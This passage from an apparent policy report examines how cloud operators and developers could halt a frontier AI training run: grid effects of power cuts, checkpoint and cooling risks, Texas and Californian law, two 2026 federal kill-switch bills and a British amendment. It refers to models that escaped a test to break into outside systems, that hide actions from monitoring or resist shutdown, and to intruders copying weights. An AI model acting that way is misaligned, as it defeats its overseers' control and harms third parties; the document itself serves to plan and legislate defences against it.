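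That second wave matters for planning an emergency halt, because a sudden cut at one large campus could push neighbouring data centres unrelated to the run onto their generators. The grid loses the same load whether the chips stop or move to batteries, so switching off all the machines remotely at once could have the same effect as opening the main breaker.

The danger depends on how much power the run uses. A run on 100,000 GB200 chips uses about 209 megawatts for computing equipment, or up to 293 with Epoch AI's allowance for cooling and other overheads. If frequency rises in proportion to the lost demand, as it roughly does for small changes, cutting that run would raise it by about 0.009 hertz, a fifth of the rise in 2024. This would have little effect on the grid as a whole, though the voltage near the site could still jump.

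With the same allowance, the whole Colossus 2 campus would draw about 1,740 megawatts on Epoch AI's latest estimate. If the grid supplied all of it, cutting it instantly would remove more demand than the 2024 event did, and from a single site. Shutting down in ten equal steps a minute apart would limit each drop to about 174 megawatts and still meet a 15-minute deadline.

A staged cut lets part of the run continue for several more minutes. The order suggested for the contract limits the harm by cutting off the outside network and the rollout machines first. The operator should also phone the grid's control room when the cut begins, so that staff there can reduce generation and adjust the voltage. If the model is still attacking other systems and nobody can close the network, the operator should cut everything at once, because the Virginia grid survived larger shocks than most single sites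 could cause.

Restarting needs similar care because a sudden return of demand also upsets the balance. NERC wants agreements with large customers to limit how quickly they reconnect. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, an AWS engineer writing in his own name, argues that data centres should give the grid a planned restart sequence. The developer should therefore include the grid company's reconnection limit when it estimates how long a halt will last.

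### What sudden power loss does to a run

Large training runs already recover from several crashes a day. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100 chips. But most of the interruptions came from faults in individual parts, so the rest of the cluster still had power and software could automatically replace the broken machine and resume training. Cutting power to the whole building shuts down that software too.

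The run loses the work since its last checkpoint, as it does in any halt that switches the machines off. If the power goes out during a save, the new checkpoint may be incomplete, and the developer then has to go back to the previous one. Well-designed software keeps the previous checkpoint until the new one is complete.

Some systems save checkpoints to the memory of other machines first, because this is faster, and copy them to disk less often. This protects the run if one machine fails, but cutting power to the building erases every copy that exists only in memory. A developer using such a system could lose hours of work instead of minutes, so it should keep recent copies on disks with their own power supply.

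The safe way to shut down liquid-cooled racks is to stop the chips first and leave the pumps running for a few minutes. Nearly all of the 132 kilowatts that a GB200 rack draws becomes heat. If the pumps lost power while the chips kept running, 50 litres of water in the rack's cooling loop would warm by about 0.6 degrees a second, or 30 degrees in 48 seconds. The chips would slow down or shut off automatically to prevent damage, but an operator should not rely on that protection across thousands of racks.

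Cutting power to the chips and pumps together is less risky than cutting it only to the pumps, because the chips stop producing heat straight away. The bigger problem is the restart, when staff need to check the pumps and pressure and look for leaks before they turn the racks back on. It is hard to estimate from Strasbourg or Daejeon how many parts would fail after a power cut, because the fires did so much of the damage.

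Even when the job ends normally, power use falls sharply. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when its chips all paused or resumed together, and today's largest runs use several times as many chips. Smoothing software can bring demand down gradually, but it can also mislead an inspector after a halt, so the operator could leave it on for the first few minutes after the model has stopped and then switch it off.

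### When to cut the whole building

Remote switch-off should come first, because it affects only the listed racks and leaves the cooling on. It is also much cheaper if a building-level cut means a longer restart. Suppose a remote shutdown idles 100,000 H100 chips for six hours and a building-level cut idles them for two days. At AWS's July price, the extra 42 hours would cost about $21.8 million in rent, not counting repairs or other customers' losses.

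If the management controllers do not respond or an intruder controls them, staff can still isolate the model by disconnecting the building's outside fibre by hand. A building has far fewer of these cables than racks. The operator can then cut power one distribution unit at a time, starting with the racks that run rollouts. This is slower than using one large switch, but it keeps power on for other tenants and disturbs the grid less.

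Cutting power to the whole building is therefore the best choice in only a few situations, such as when the operator cannot tell which racks hold the run, perhaps because an intruder has altered the records or the model has spread to machines that are not on the list. Another is when the operator has failed to isolate the network and the model is doing serious harm elsewhere. In either case, a few hours of disruption for other customers could be justified.

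Cutting power to a whole building is useful only if it is fast. At Strasbourg, making the power safe took at least an hour and a half, and electricians might have finished sooner by switching off the racks one by one. Before hosting a training run, an operator that promises a building-level cut should rehearse it one room at a time, with the generators disabled, and measure how long the batteries last.

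## Texas's rules for disconnecting data centres from the grid

Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, the Texas grid operator can order a utility to disconnect a large data centre during a power shortage, even if the company running the site objects. The law does not mention AI, but it creates an arrangement that a developer would want from a cloud operator, in which an outside party can cut off the site using equipment already in place.

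### Which sites can lose power

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages the state's main grid. During a long freeze in February 2021, millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the new law could prevent a repeat. The problem has become more urgent as demand has grown. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), ERCOT expected 130 to 150 gigawatts of extra demand by 2030, compared with peak demand of 86 gigawatts in 2024.

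The broadest power in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* applies during firm load shed, when utilities disconnect customers as a last resort because supply cannot meet demand. It covers sites that connect to high-voltage transmission lines after 31 December 2025, except for certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities. The statute sets no minimum size for this power, although Utility Dive reports one of 75 megawatts. That threshold belongs to two other parts of the law, on backup generators and on customers who volunteer to use less electricity in return for payment.

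The law also lets the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, set conditions for large sites that share a connection with an existing power plant. The commission did this on 23 July 2026 for a planned 260-megawatt AI data centre next to a wind farm, as Utility Dive reported.

| Power | Which sites | Notice | What the site must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm load shed | New sites on transmission lines, of any size | None fixed; the utility confers with the site if feasible | Stop drawing some or all of its grid power |
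| Backup-generation order | New or expanded sites above 75 MW whose own generators can carry at least half their demand | "Reasonable notice" that an order may come | Run the generators or use less power |
| Paid reduction | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 MW | At least 24 hours | Stay at reduced power until the emergency ends or a safe return is possible |
| Order of July 2026 | One AI data centre beside a wind farm | 60 minutes "when practicable" | Be able to drop its full load within 30 minutes |

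In July, the commission also adopted more general rules on how large sites should behave during brief grid faults (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). Ride-through means staying connected when the voltage dips briefly, which the Virginia data centres failed to do in 2024. Texas therefore wants data centres to stay connected during short faults but disconnect when ERCOT orders them to.

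In September, the commission adopted standards for connecting large customers. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee in the March draft and extended some of the draft's deadlines. The draft also included the backup-generation order, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, and the statute requires the standards to include it.

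There seems to be no public report of ERCOT using its new power over data centres, or of a utility testing it on a working site. The power may apply to few sites so far. In August 2026, ERCOT paused approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing grid power, according to Mondaq's *Texas Demonstrates Expanded Risks For Data Center Developers*. The pause came after the governor ordered an audit. The final results are due in December, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026).

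In July, the commission and ERCOT also asked state lawmakers to clarify the two bodies' authority to set further reliability requirements for data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026).

### How an order reaches the site

The statute leaves much of the timing to ERCOT and the utilities, but an order would probably travel like this:

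1. ERCOT sees that supply is running short. It warns large sites with backup generators that it may order them to use those generators.
2. ERCOT calls on the power plants and customers that it pays to help in a shortage. Volunteers in the new paid service need a day's notice, so ERCOT would have to contact them before the emergency.
3. If the shortage continues, ERCOT directs the utility to make the sites with backup generators run them or use less power.
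4. If that is not enough, ERCOT orders firm load shed.
5. The utility contacts the data centre, if there is time, so that the site can reduce its load in an orderly way.
6. If the site does not comply, the utility disconnects it with the equipment installed before the site joined the grid.
7. The site reconnects when ERCOT and the utility decide that the grid can support it.

ERCOT doesn't need access to the data centre's computers at any point, and the utility does not need the owner's permission.

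### What a developer and a cloud operator could copy

The most useful idea in the Texas law is that the utility must have the disconnection equipment in place before the site connects. The customer badly wants the connection at that point, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. A developer could similarly refuse to start a training run until the operator has installed and demonstrated its switches. Pausing a run to install them later would leave expensive chips idle, so both companies would be tempted to delay the installation.

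The arrangement also depends on having someone who can respond at any hour. Utilities staff their control rooms day and night. Cloud operators have similar rooms for their own equipment, but the person on duty needs to know what a halt request is and have permission to act on it.

ERCOT's trigger is harder to copy because no instrument measures whether a model is dangerous. ERCOT can detect a power shortage from falling reserves or a falling grid frequency, and it doesn't need the data centre to agree that there is an emergency. For most emergencies in training runs, the trigger would have to be a valid request from the developer. The developer and the cloud operator could add a measurable trigger for one case, such as the developer's monitoring signal stopping for ten minutes with nobody answering the phone. The operator might then block outside network access, which is easy to undo if the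 cause was a broken server.

The statute does not require anyone to test the equipment after installing it. A developer should still require tests, because breakers can stick and phone numbers can go out of date.

The July order gives the clearest deadline, but it is too slow for some AI emergencies. At ten gigabits per second, an intruder could copy out the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model before the deadline. The order lets the site's operator volunteer to respond within ten minutes, but an intruder could still copy more than a third of the weights in that time. The hour's notice helps a site save its work and start its generators, but it would also give an intruder an extra hour if the operator had not already closed the network.

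The data centre covered by the order is the second one planned at the wind farm, and the two would together use about 525 megawatts, roughly twice what the wind farm can produce. Crusoe, which is developing the new site, and Ensign, which plans to operate it, argued that taking all of it offline was disproportionate when the first site already had to disconnect. The commission decided that leaving the second site on would defeat the purpose of freeing the wind farm's output for everyone else. A customer that wants to keep part of a training run going could make the same argument to a cloud operator, so the contract should specify whether a halt covers the whole run.

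In June 2026, ERCOT set out a way for large customers to connect to the grid if they agree to let it curtail their power use, Utility Dive reported. A cloud operator has no comparable reason to accept a halt clause, though a developer may persuade it by paying for the clause or making it a condition of a large contract.

### Why the computing can continue

Senate Bill 6 lets a data centre with enough backup choose between running its generators and using less power during a grid emergency. If it runs its generators, a training run inside can continue throughout the emergency, because ERCOT only needs the site to stop drawing power from the grid.

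The law defines backup as generators able to carry half of a site's demand. At a site with 100,000 GB200 chips, such generators would keep about 50,000 chips running after the utility disconnected it, and an automatic restart might resume the training run on those.

The Texas rules may encourage operators to build sites that are harder to switch off. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, wrote after the July order that data centres sharing a connection with a power plant now needed "full backup capacity". He meant enough to run the site without the grid for a meaningful time, though he called this an "untested assumption". An operator that built that much backup to satisfy ERCOT would have more generators to disable when a developer asked for a halt.

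A utility cannot cut power to a data centre that has its own power plant and no grid connection. Even at a connected site, a developer could not use Senate Bill 6 to stop its own run. The law gives ERCOT and the utilities these powers for grid emergencies, and a model breaking into other companies' computers would not count as one. The developer still needs an agreement with someone who can cut the power between the backup supply and the chips.

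### Slowing a cluster on request

A data centre can also respond to a power shortage by slowing its work. Emerald AI, which makes software for this purpose, tested the idea at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix in May 2025. Its partners included Nvidia, the local utility Salt River Project and the Electric Power Research Institute. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*. Most of them work for Emerald AI, so the company was largely assessing its own product.

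The cluster had 256 Nvidia A100 chips, which ran both training jobs and jobs that used finished models. On 1 and 3 May, when local electricity demand was near its peak, the software cut the cluster's power use by 25 per cent for three hours. It reduced the power gradually over 15 minutes and restored it just as gradually, as the utilities had asked.

Depending on its category, each job could slow down by at most 0, 10, 25 or 50 per cent over several hours. Colangelo and colleagues report that all 212 jobs in their 33 experiments stayed within these limits. They had put every job that trained a model from scratch in the 50 per cent category, and a developer paying for a frontier run might not accept that much slowdown.

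The software could save power by capping each chip's power use, giving a job fewer chips, or pausing a job. To pause a training job, it signalled the training program to save a checkpoint and then suspended it. This is a small, orderly version of an emergency halt, and is evidence that an outside request can automatically make a training job save and stop.

But the method depended on software running on the machines it controlled. A management program on each node received the commands, and the training program had to respond to the request to save. An intruder with administrator rights could have removed the management program or lifted the power cap. The trial therefore resembles a developer-side stop and provides little evidence about an operator-side cut.

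The trial was also small. An A100 is typically rated at about 400 watts, so 256 of them draw around 102 kilowatts, and a quarter of that is about 26 kilowatts. A single rack of GB200 chips draws five times those 26 kilowatts. Colangelo and colleagues measured the power drawn by the chips, not by the whole building, and call for larger trials that measure both.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial of faster cuts, which ran for five days on 96 newer Nvidia chips at a Nebius data centre in London. The British grid company National Grid and the Electric Power Research Institute sent requests to cut power, some without warning. In a test based on a lightning strike in 2019, the cluster reduced its power by about 30 per cent within 40 seconds. In other tests, it cut power by 40 per cent in about a minute and held reductions of 10 to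 40 per cent for two to ten hours. The software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish.

These fast response times suggest that human decisions would account for most of the delay in a well-prepared halt. But a model running at 60 per cent power can still attack other systems. The software also protected the most important jobs by slowing or delaying the others first. A developer would probably give its largest training run top priority, so the run that caused the emergency might continue at nearly full speed while the software paused the other jobs.

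Some of this software could work against a halt. To relieve the Virginia grid, Williams and colleagues also moved 10 per cent of a model's live requests from a cluster in Virginia to one in Illinois. In an emergency halt, a similar system might respond to machines going offline at one site by sending their work to another. The operator should switch off any such system before starting to shut down machines.

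In August 2025, Google announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce the power its machine-learning work uses when the grid is under strain. It had previously tried this with a utility in Omaha. Google develops its own models and runs its own data centres, so it can decide itself which work to delay. A developer that rents chips would have to agree with the cloud operator on which jobs may slow down and which must stop.

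The Phoenix and London trials did not include a request to shut down the whole cluster. A test on that scale would be cheap, since leaving 256 H100 chips idle for three hours would cost about $4,000 at AWS's July price. For a fair test of an operator-side cut, the shutdown should begin without warning, and the operator should have to complete it without help from the software on the machines.

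## American bills on shutdown capability, from SB 1047 to 2026

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required both the developer and the company operating the machines to be able to stop a large AI training run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The next year, Texas passed a law requiring disconnection equipment at new data centres to protect the power grid. Two bills introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 revive parts of SB 1047's shutdown requirement, but neither would require a cloud operator to have a shutdown switch.

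### SB 1047's duty on both companies

The bill mainly concerned models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, a "full shutdown" means that three things stop operating:

- the training of such a model;
- any such model that the developer controls;
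- every derivative of the model that the developer controls.

Derivatives include unmodified copies and many fine-tuned versions, so copies used for tests or rollouts would count. Under this definition, OpenAI's halt in July 2026 was incomplete until it shut down the leftover checkpoint on the 29th.

Before starting the initial training, the developer would have needed the ability to "promptly" carry out a full shutdown. It would also have had to describe in detail the conditions for a shutdown, and publish the plan with sensitive parts removed. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance each year.

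The bill placed a separate duty on anyone operating a "computing cluster", which it defined as a set of machines that can be used to train AI, are linked by data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and have a combined theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 can theoretically perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, so roughly 50,000 of them would qualify. The machines could be linked indirectly, through other machines, so two sites like Microsoft's Fairwater data centres might count as a single cluster if long-distance fibre counts as data-centre networking.

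Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have needed to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the resources the customer was using to train or run models. This is close to what a developer would want from its cloud operator, because the operator's switch would work independently of the developer's own.

The bill would also have required operators to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model, and to record the IP addresses and times of administrative access. An investigator could have used those records to find out who had restarted a job after a halt.

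SB 1047 did not specify who could ask an operator to use its shutdown switch. An operator that built one and then ignored the developer's call might still have complied with the law. California's attorney general could have asked a court for an order, but getting one would have taken longer than a few minutes. The bill also set no deadline in minutes for a shutdown and did not require drills. A developer would still have needed a contract with the operator, though it would have been easier to negotiate if every large operator already had the equipment.

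The penalties for operators would have been small. A first violation would have carried a penalty of up to $50,000, less than six minutes' rent for 100,000 H100 chips at AWS's July price. Penalties for related violations could total at most $10 million. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation.

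### The objections and the veto

The shutdown duty was most controversial among supporters of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on these models if someone could switch them off. Wiener replied that the duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, and the final text includes that limit.

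The limit dealt with the objection but also left published and stolen copies outside the developer's duty. The operator's duty went a little further because it covered models under the customer's control. An operator would therefore have needed to be able to stop a large customer from running someone else's open-weight model.

Another worry was that a shutdown could interrupt hospitals, power companies or other essential services that depended on a model. The bill required developers to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when they carried out a shutdown. It did not require this of operators, who would know less about how a model was being used. The risk is much smaller for a model still in training, which has no customers, unless the halt also affects other tenants in the building.

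Technology companies also objected to the cost and legal risk. Wiener argued that the bill covered only developers spending over $100 million on a model, and that the largest of them had already promised to test their models for serious dangers.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, writing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That is a reasonable criticism of the bill's scope, but not an argument against a shutdown capability for the largest training runs.

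In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It omits both of SB 1047's shutdown duties, so California still does not require operators to be able to stop a customer's training run.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026, the federal government stopped the use of Anthropic's models without a dedicated shutdown law by issuing an export-control order. Export controls restrict which foreign people and countries may receive sensitive technology. Anthropic complied by withdrawing access to the models, and nobody cut off any hardware.

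Withdrawing access works for a finished model because users reach it through accounts that the developer can close. A training run has no users to disconnect, so closing accounts would not stop it. The June order therefore shows that the government can get a cooperative company to stop offering a model, but it is weak evidence that the government could halt training, especially if the developer had lost control of its own systems.

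### Two federal bills with different gaps

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is a much longer bill on the oversight of large developers, with a section on emergency orders.

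| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a halt | A court, if the attorney general sued | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A violation of the law | An incident that has already happened | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Power to stop training | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, as "development" |
| Developer must have a switch | Yes, before training | Yes, but training is not mentioned | Not expressly |
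| Cloud operator must have a switch | Yes | No | No |
| Length of an order | Up to the court | No limit given | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
| Main penalties | Developer: up to 30% of the model's computing cost. Operator: up to $10 million in total | $20 million a day for defying an order | $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |

The Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to stop "inference" (running a model to produce answers or actions), end users' access, suspend particular accounts and "shut down" the technology. The list does not mention training. "Shut down" could include ending training, but the other items all concern models already in use, so a reading that excludes training is more natural.

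The difference matters less for reinforcement learning, because rollouts are a form of inference. If the department ordered a developer to stop all inference, the training machines would soon run out of new attempts to learn from. The order would also stop the part of the run in which the model can act on other systems. It would not interrupt the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns mainly from existing text.

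The bill's treatment of faulty switches is more worrying, because it would excuse a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose switch failed during an emergency might therefore face no penalty if it repaired the switch in that time. The exemption makes sense for a paperwork error, but it gives developers less reason to test their switches beforehand.

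The FRONTIER Act has the opposite gap. It would clearly allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model's development, but it does not expressly require anyone to prepare for such an order. Large developers would have to publish a framework covering how they respond to serious incidents and protect their weights. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks and might be able to include a shutdown capability, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no such requirement.

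### What would count as an emergency

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could act only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended model behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The bill also covers incidents that could occur without hurting anyone: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model hiding its actions from monitoring, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

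The incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in, which came just before the bill, began inside a test, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover that kind of incident. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. A developer might also claim that rollouts are structured testing. Congress could settle both questions by ending the exemption once a model reaches a system outside the test.

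Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act before an incident occurs if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

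Neither bill covers every reason a developer might have for an emergency halt. A model attacking outside systems could qualify under both, depending on the expected damage. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a human intruder copying the weights, but neither that theft alone nor a failure of the monitoring software would justify an emergency order. A developer should therefore give its cloud operator more reasons to act than either bill gives the government, or require no reason.

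Information could also reach the government too late. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire independent organisations to assess their safety measures. Those organisations would have up to 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. An intruder could finish copying a model's weights long before either deadline.

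### How long a halt could last

The Commerce Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the risk was too urgent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the halt, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order. That order would last 90 days and could be renewed with a new supporting finding.

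A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Courts could not intervene before a final order, except on constitutional claims. The Secretary would have to state the conditions for lifting the order, and lift it once the developer met them.

The Kill Switch Act sets no end date for a shutdown order and no conditions for a restart. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

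The Kill Switch Act has stronger provisions for checking that a halt has happened. After the company confirmed that it had carried out an order, the department would have to verify this through an audit, technical records, an inspection or other forensic work. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records. The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act has no comparable check. This is a serious omission because OpenAI's total chip use barely changed after its halt in July.

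Civil penalties might not be enough to make a developer obey. At AWS's July list price, the 108,000 GB200 chips in the invented call would cost about $27.4 million a day, so leaving them idle would cost more than the FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day for a single continuing violation or the Kill Switch Act's $20 million. A large developer would pay less than the list price and could use the chips for another model, which would narrow or reverse the difference. The possibility of prison is probably a stronger deterrent for the executives deciding whether to comply.

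### One unreleased model at two sites

The run in the invented call, in which the cloud operator owns one site and leases the other, is a useful test case. Suppose the model is unreleased and the developer also earns several billion dollars a year from an older one.

The Kill Switch Act covers systems whose computing would cost over $100 million at market prices, and the run would exceed that in less than four days at the AWS price. It would reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about a week if the chips achieved 30 per cent of their peak performance.

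It is less clear that the Kill Switch Act covers an unreleased model. The act applies to a company that offers covered technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The developer qualifies through its older model, and the definition of covered technology does not require a system to be on sale. On that reading, the department could issue an order about the new model. But Broadband Breakfast describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, and the developer's lawyers could argue the same. A developer with no released models would fall outside the bill.

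The FRONTIER Act is clearer because it covers development and internal use as well as release, and its emergency orders can apply to a developer with no revenue. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with the required amount of computing, so a developer might claim that an unfinished run does not count. This argument is weak because, if it were accepted, the power to suspend development would have little use.

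| Party | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Receives the order and must carry it out, if the bill covers the model | Receives the order and must stop the run at both sites |
| Cloud operator | Receives no order and has no duty as the supplier of the machines | Receives no order, but may be bound once it has notice |
| South's landlord | No duty | Probably none, unless it knowingly helps the run continue |

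Under either bill, one order could cover the whole run, because both apply to a company and its models rather than to a particular building. An order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover modified versions of the model unless it excluded them. Neither bill would give the government direct control over the machines or require the developer to know where they are. If the developer's account stopped working, the developer could comply only by asking the operator to stop the run, and the operator's help would depend on their contract.

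The FRONTIER Act might still apply to the operator. An emergency order would bind anyone who has "actual notice" of it and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended work. Federal courts use similar language to decide who must obey an injunction. A cloud operator that knowingly kept supplying machines for a suspended run could be in violation and face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The Commerce Department should therefore send the operator a copy of any order as soon as it serves the developer.

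That would give the operator a reason to make a cut, but to make it quickly the operator would also need to know which racks held the suspended model, because the order might let the developer continue other work. The developer and operator could prepare by treating an authenticated government order as another valid halt request, using the same rack list. The operator should confirm the order by calling a government number it already has.

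The Kill Switch Act could apply to cloud operators such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they sell access to AI models through their own platforms. They may have to be able to stop those services, but that duty would not extend to a customer's training run in the same data centre.

In the invented call, the operator closed the outside network six minutes after the alarm. A cabinet secretary would hardly have heard about the problem by then, so a federal order would be more useful the next morning, if the developer's executives wanted to restart the run before anyone understood what had happened. The contract's hold lasts only one hour, but a provisional order could keep the run suspended for up to 45 days.

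### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill had become law by early December. The Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January, according to Broadband Breakfast. Even if Congress did so, the department would then have 90 days to write the rules requiring companies to have a switch.

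The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its sponsors are still changing it. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was not yet available.

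Congress would also have to reconcile the two bills if it wanted both. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that section of the Act. The Kill Switch Act does not. The same clause would prevent the government from using export controls for that purpose, though it could still use them for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

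The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a more drastic bill proposed in September, would pause the training of systems above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had enough staff and had set safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The department could also order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The House and Senate versions were both still in committee in November.

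Any of these bills that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take.

States could act sooner. Even as introduced, the FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on AI developers only in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. A requirement that cloud operators be able to shut down a customer's machines seems to fall outside all three, so California could probably revive that part of SB 1047 even if the federal bill passed.

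## The British proposal for powers to shut down data centres

Unlike the two federal bills in Congress, a British proposal would make cloud operators install a shutdown switch. In 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. It would also require data centre operators to prepare for such an order.

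Sobel attached the proposal to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends Britain's cyber-security rules to data centres. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the rules apply to sites with at least one megawatt of computing equipment, or ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own needs. One megawatt can power about 480 GB200 chips, so any site that could hold a frontier training run would be far above both thresholds. Foreign companies must also comply if they provide data centre services in Britain.

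### Four duties on operators

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would require operators whose data centres train, deploy or run AI systems to have shutdown equipment, secure communication channels and a review process for restarting, and to hold regular emergency exercises. Ministers would settle the details in regulations, so the clause sets no deadline in minutes. A developer could write the same duties into its contract with a cloud operator in any country.

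The developer should ask for the equipment to be tested on more than a handful of racks. In the invented call, 12 of the 500 racks at South did not respond to the shutdown command. A test of ten racks chosen at random would have had a 22 per cent chance of including at least one of those 12, and a test of 125 would have had a 97 per cent chance. Renting the 9,000 chips in 125 racks costs about $95,000 an hour at AWS's July list price. The test should happen before the run starts, because switching off 125 racks during training would probably stall the whole job.

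The secure channel in NC12 is for the minister's use. A developer's equivalent would be the emergency phone line and tokens described for the contract, plus a government number that the operator can call back to check an official order. That number could soon be wrong. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the department that proposed the bill no longer exists and another has taken it over. The operator should keep the number of a duty desk rather than a named official, and ring it every month.

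### What an emergency exercise would involve

NC12 calls for exercises to ensure that an operator can receive an order safely and carry it out. Receiving an order is much cheaper to practise than carrying it out. The table lists four suggested exercises for the 108,000-chip run in the invented call, with idle time priced at the July rate.

| Exercise | What happens | How often | Cost of idle chips |
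|---|---|---|---|
| Call drill | Staff complete every identity check but switch nothing off | Monthly | None |
| Network drill | The operator closes the outside connection at every site for ten minutes | Every three months | Little, because training can continue |
| Sample cut | Staff switch off 125 racks chosen at random | Before the run and during planned maintenance | $95,000 an hour |
| Full cut | Staff switch off every listed rack, and the developer restarts the job | Once before the run | $1.14 million an hour |

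A full cut that idles the chips for two hours would cost about $2.3 million, less than 0.1 per cent of the rent for a 100-day run. It is the only one of the four exercises that would show whether all the sites stop together and how long a restart takes.

The exercises should include failures, such as an officer who does not answer or a management controller that stops working. Some calls should be forgeries that the engineer should refuse. The engineer should not know which calls are drills. If the companies used a code word for drills, an intruder who learned it could persuade the operator that a real emergency was practice. It is safer to have one person in the control room who knows the call is a drill and can step in before anyone touches a switch.

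An exercise that begins with a phone call to the operator leaves out what was probably the slowest part of OpenAI's halt. The developer should also test its own on-call staff with a realistic alert that has a plausible innocent explanation, like the network scan of 27 June, to see whether they order a halt.

### The review before restart

Under NC12, a data centre could resume work only after its operator had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The clause doesn't specify who would approve the restart or how long approval could take. It applies to the whole data centre, so a bank renting racks in the same facility as the training run might also have to wait for the AI review.

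OpenAI could have met a weak version of this duty in early July by repairing its compromised server, even though it overlooked the model behaviour that had broken it. A useful review has to explain what the model did as well as the damage it caused.

A developer could require written answers to these questions before a restart:

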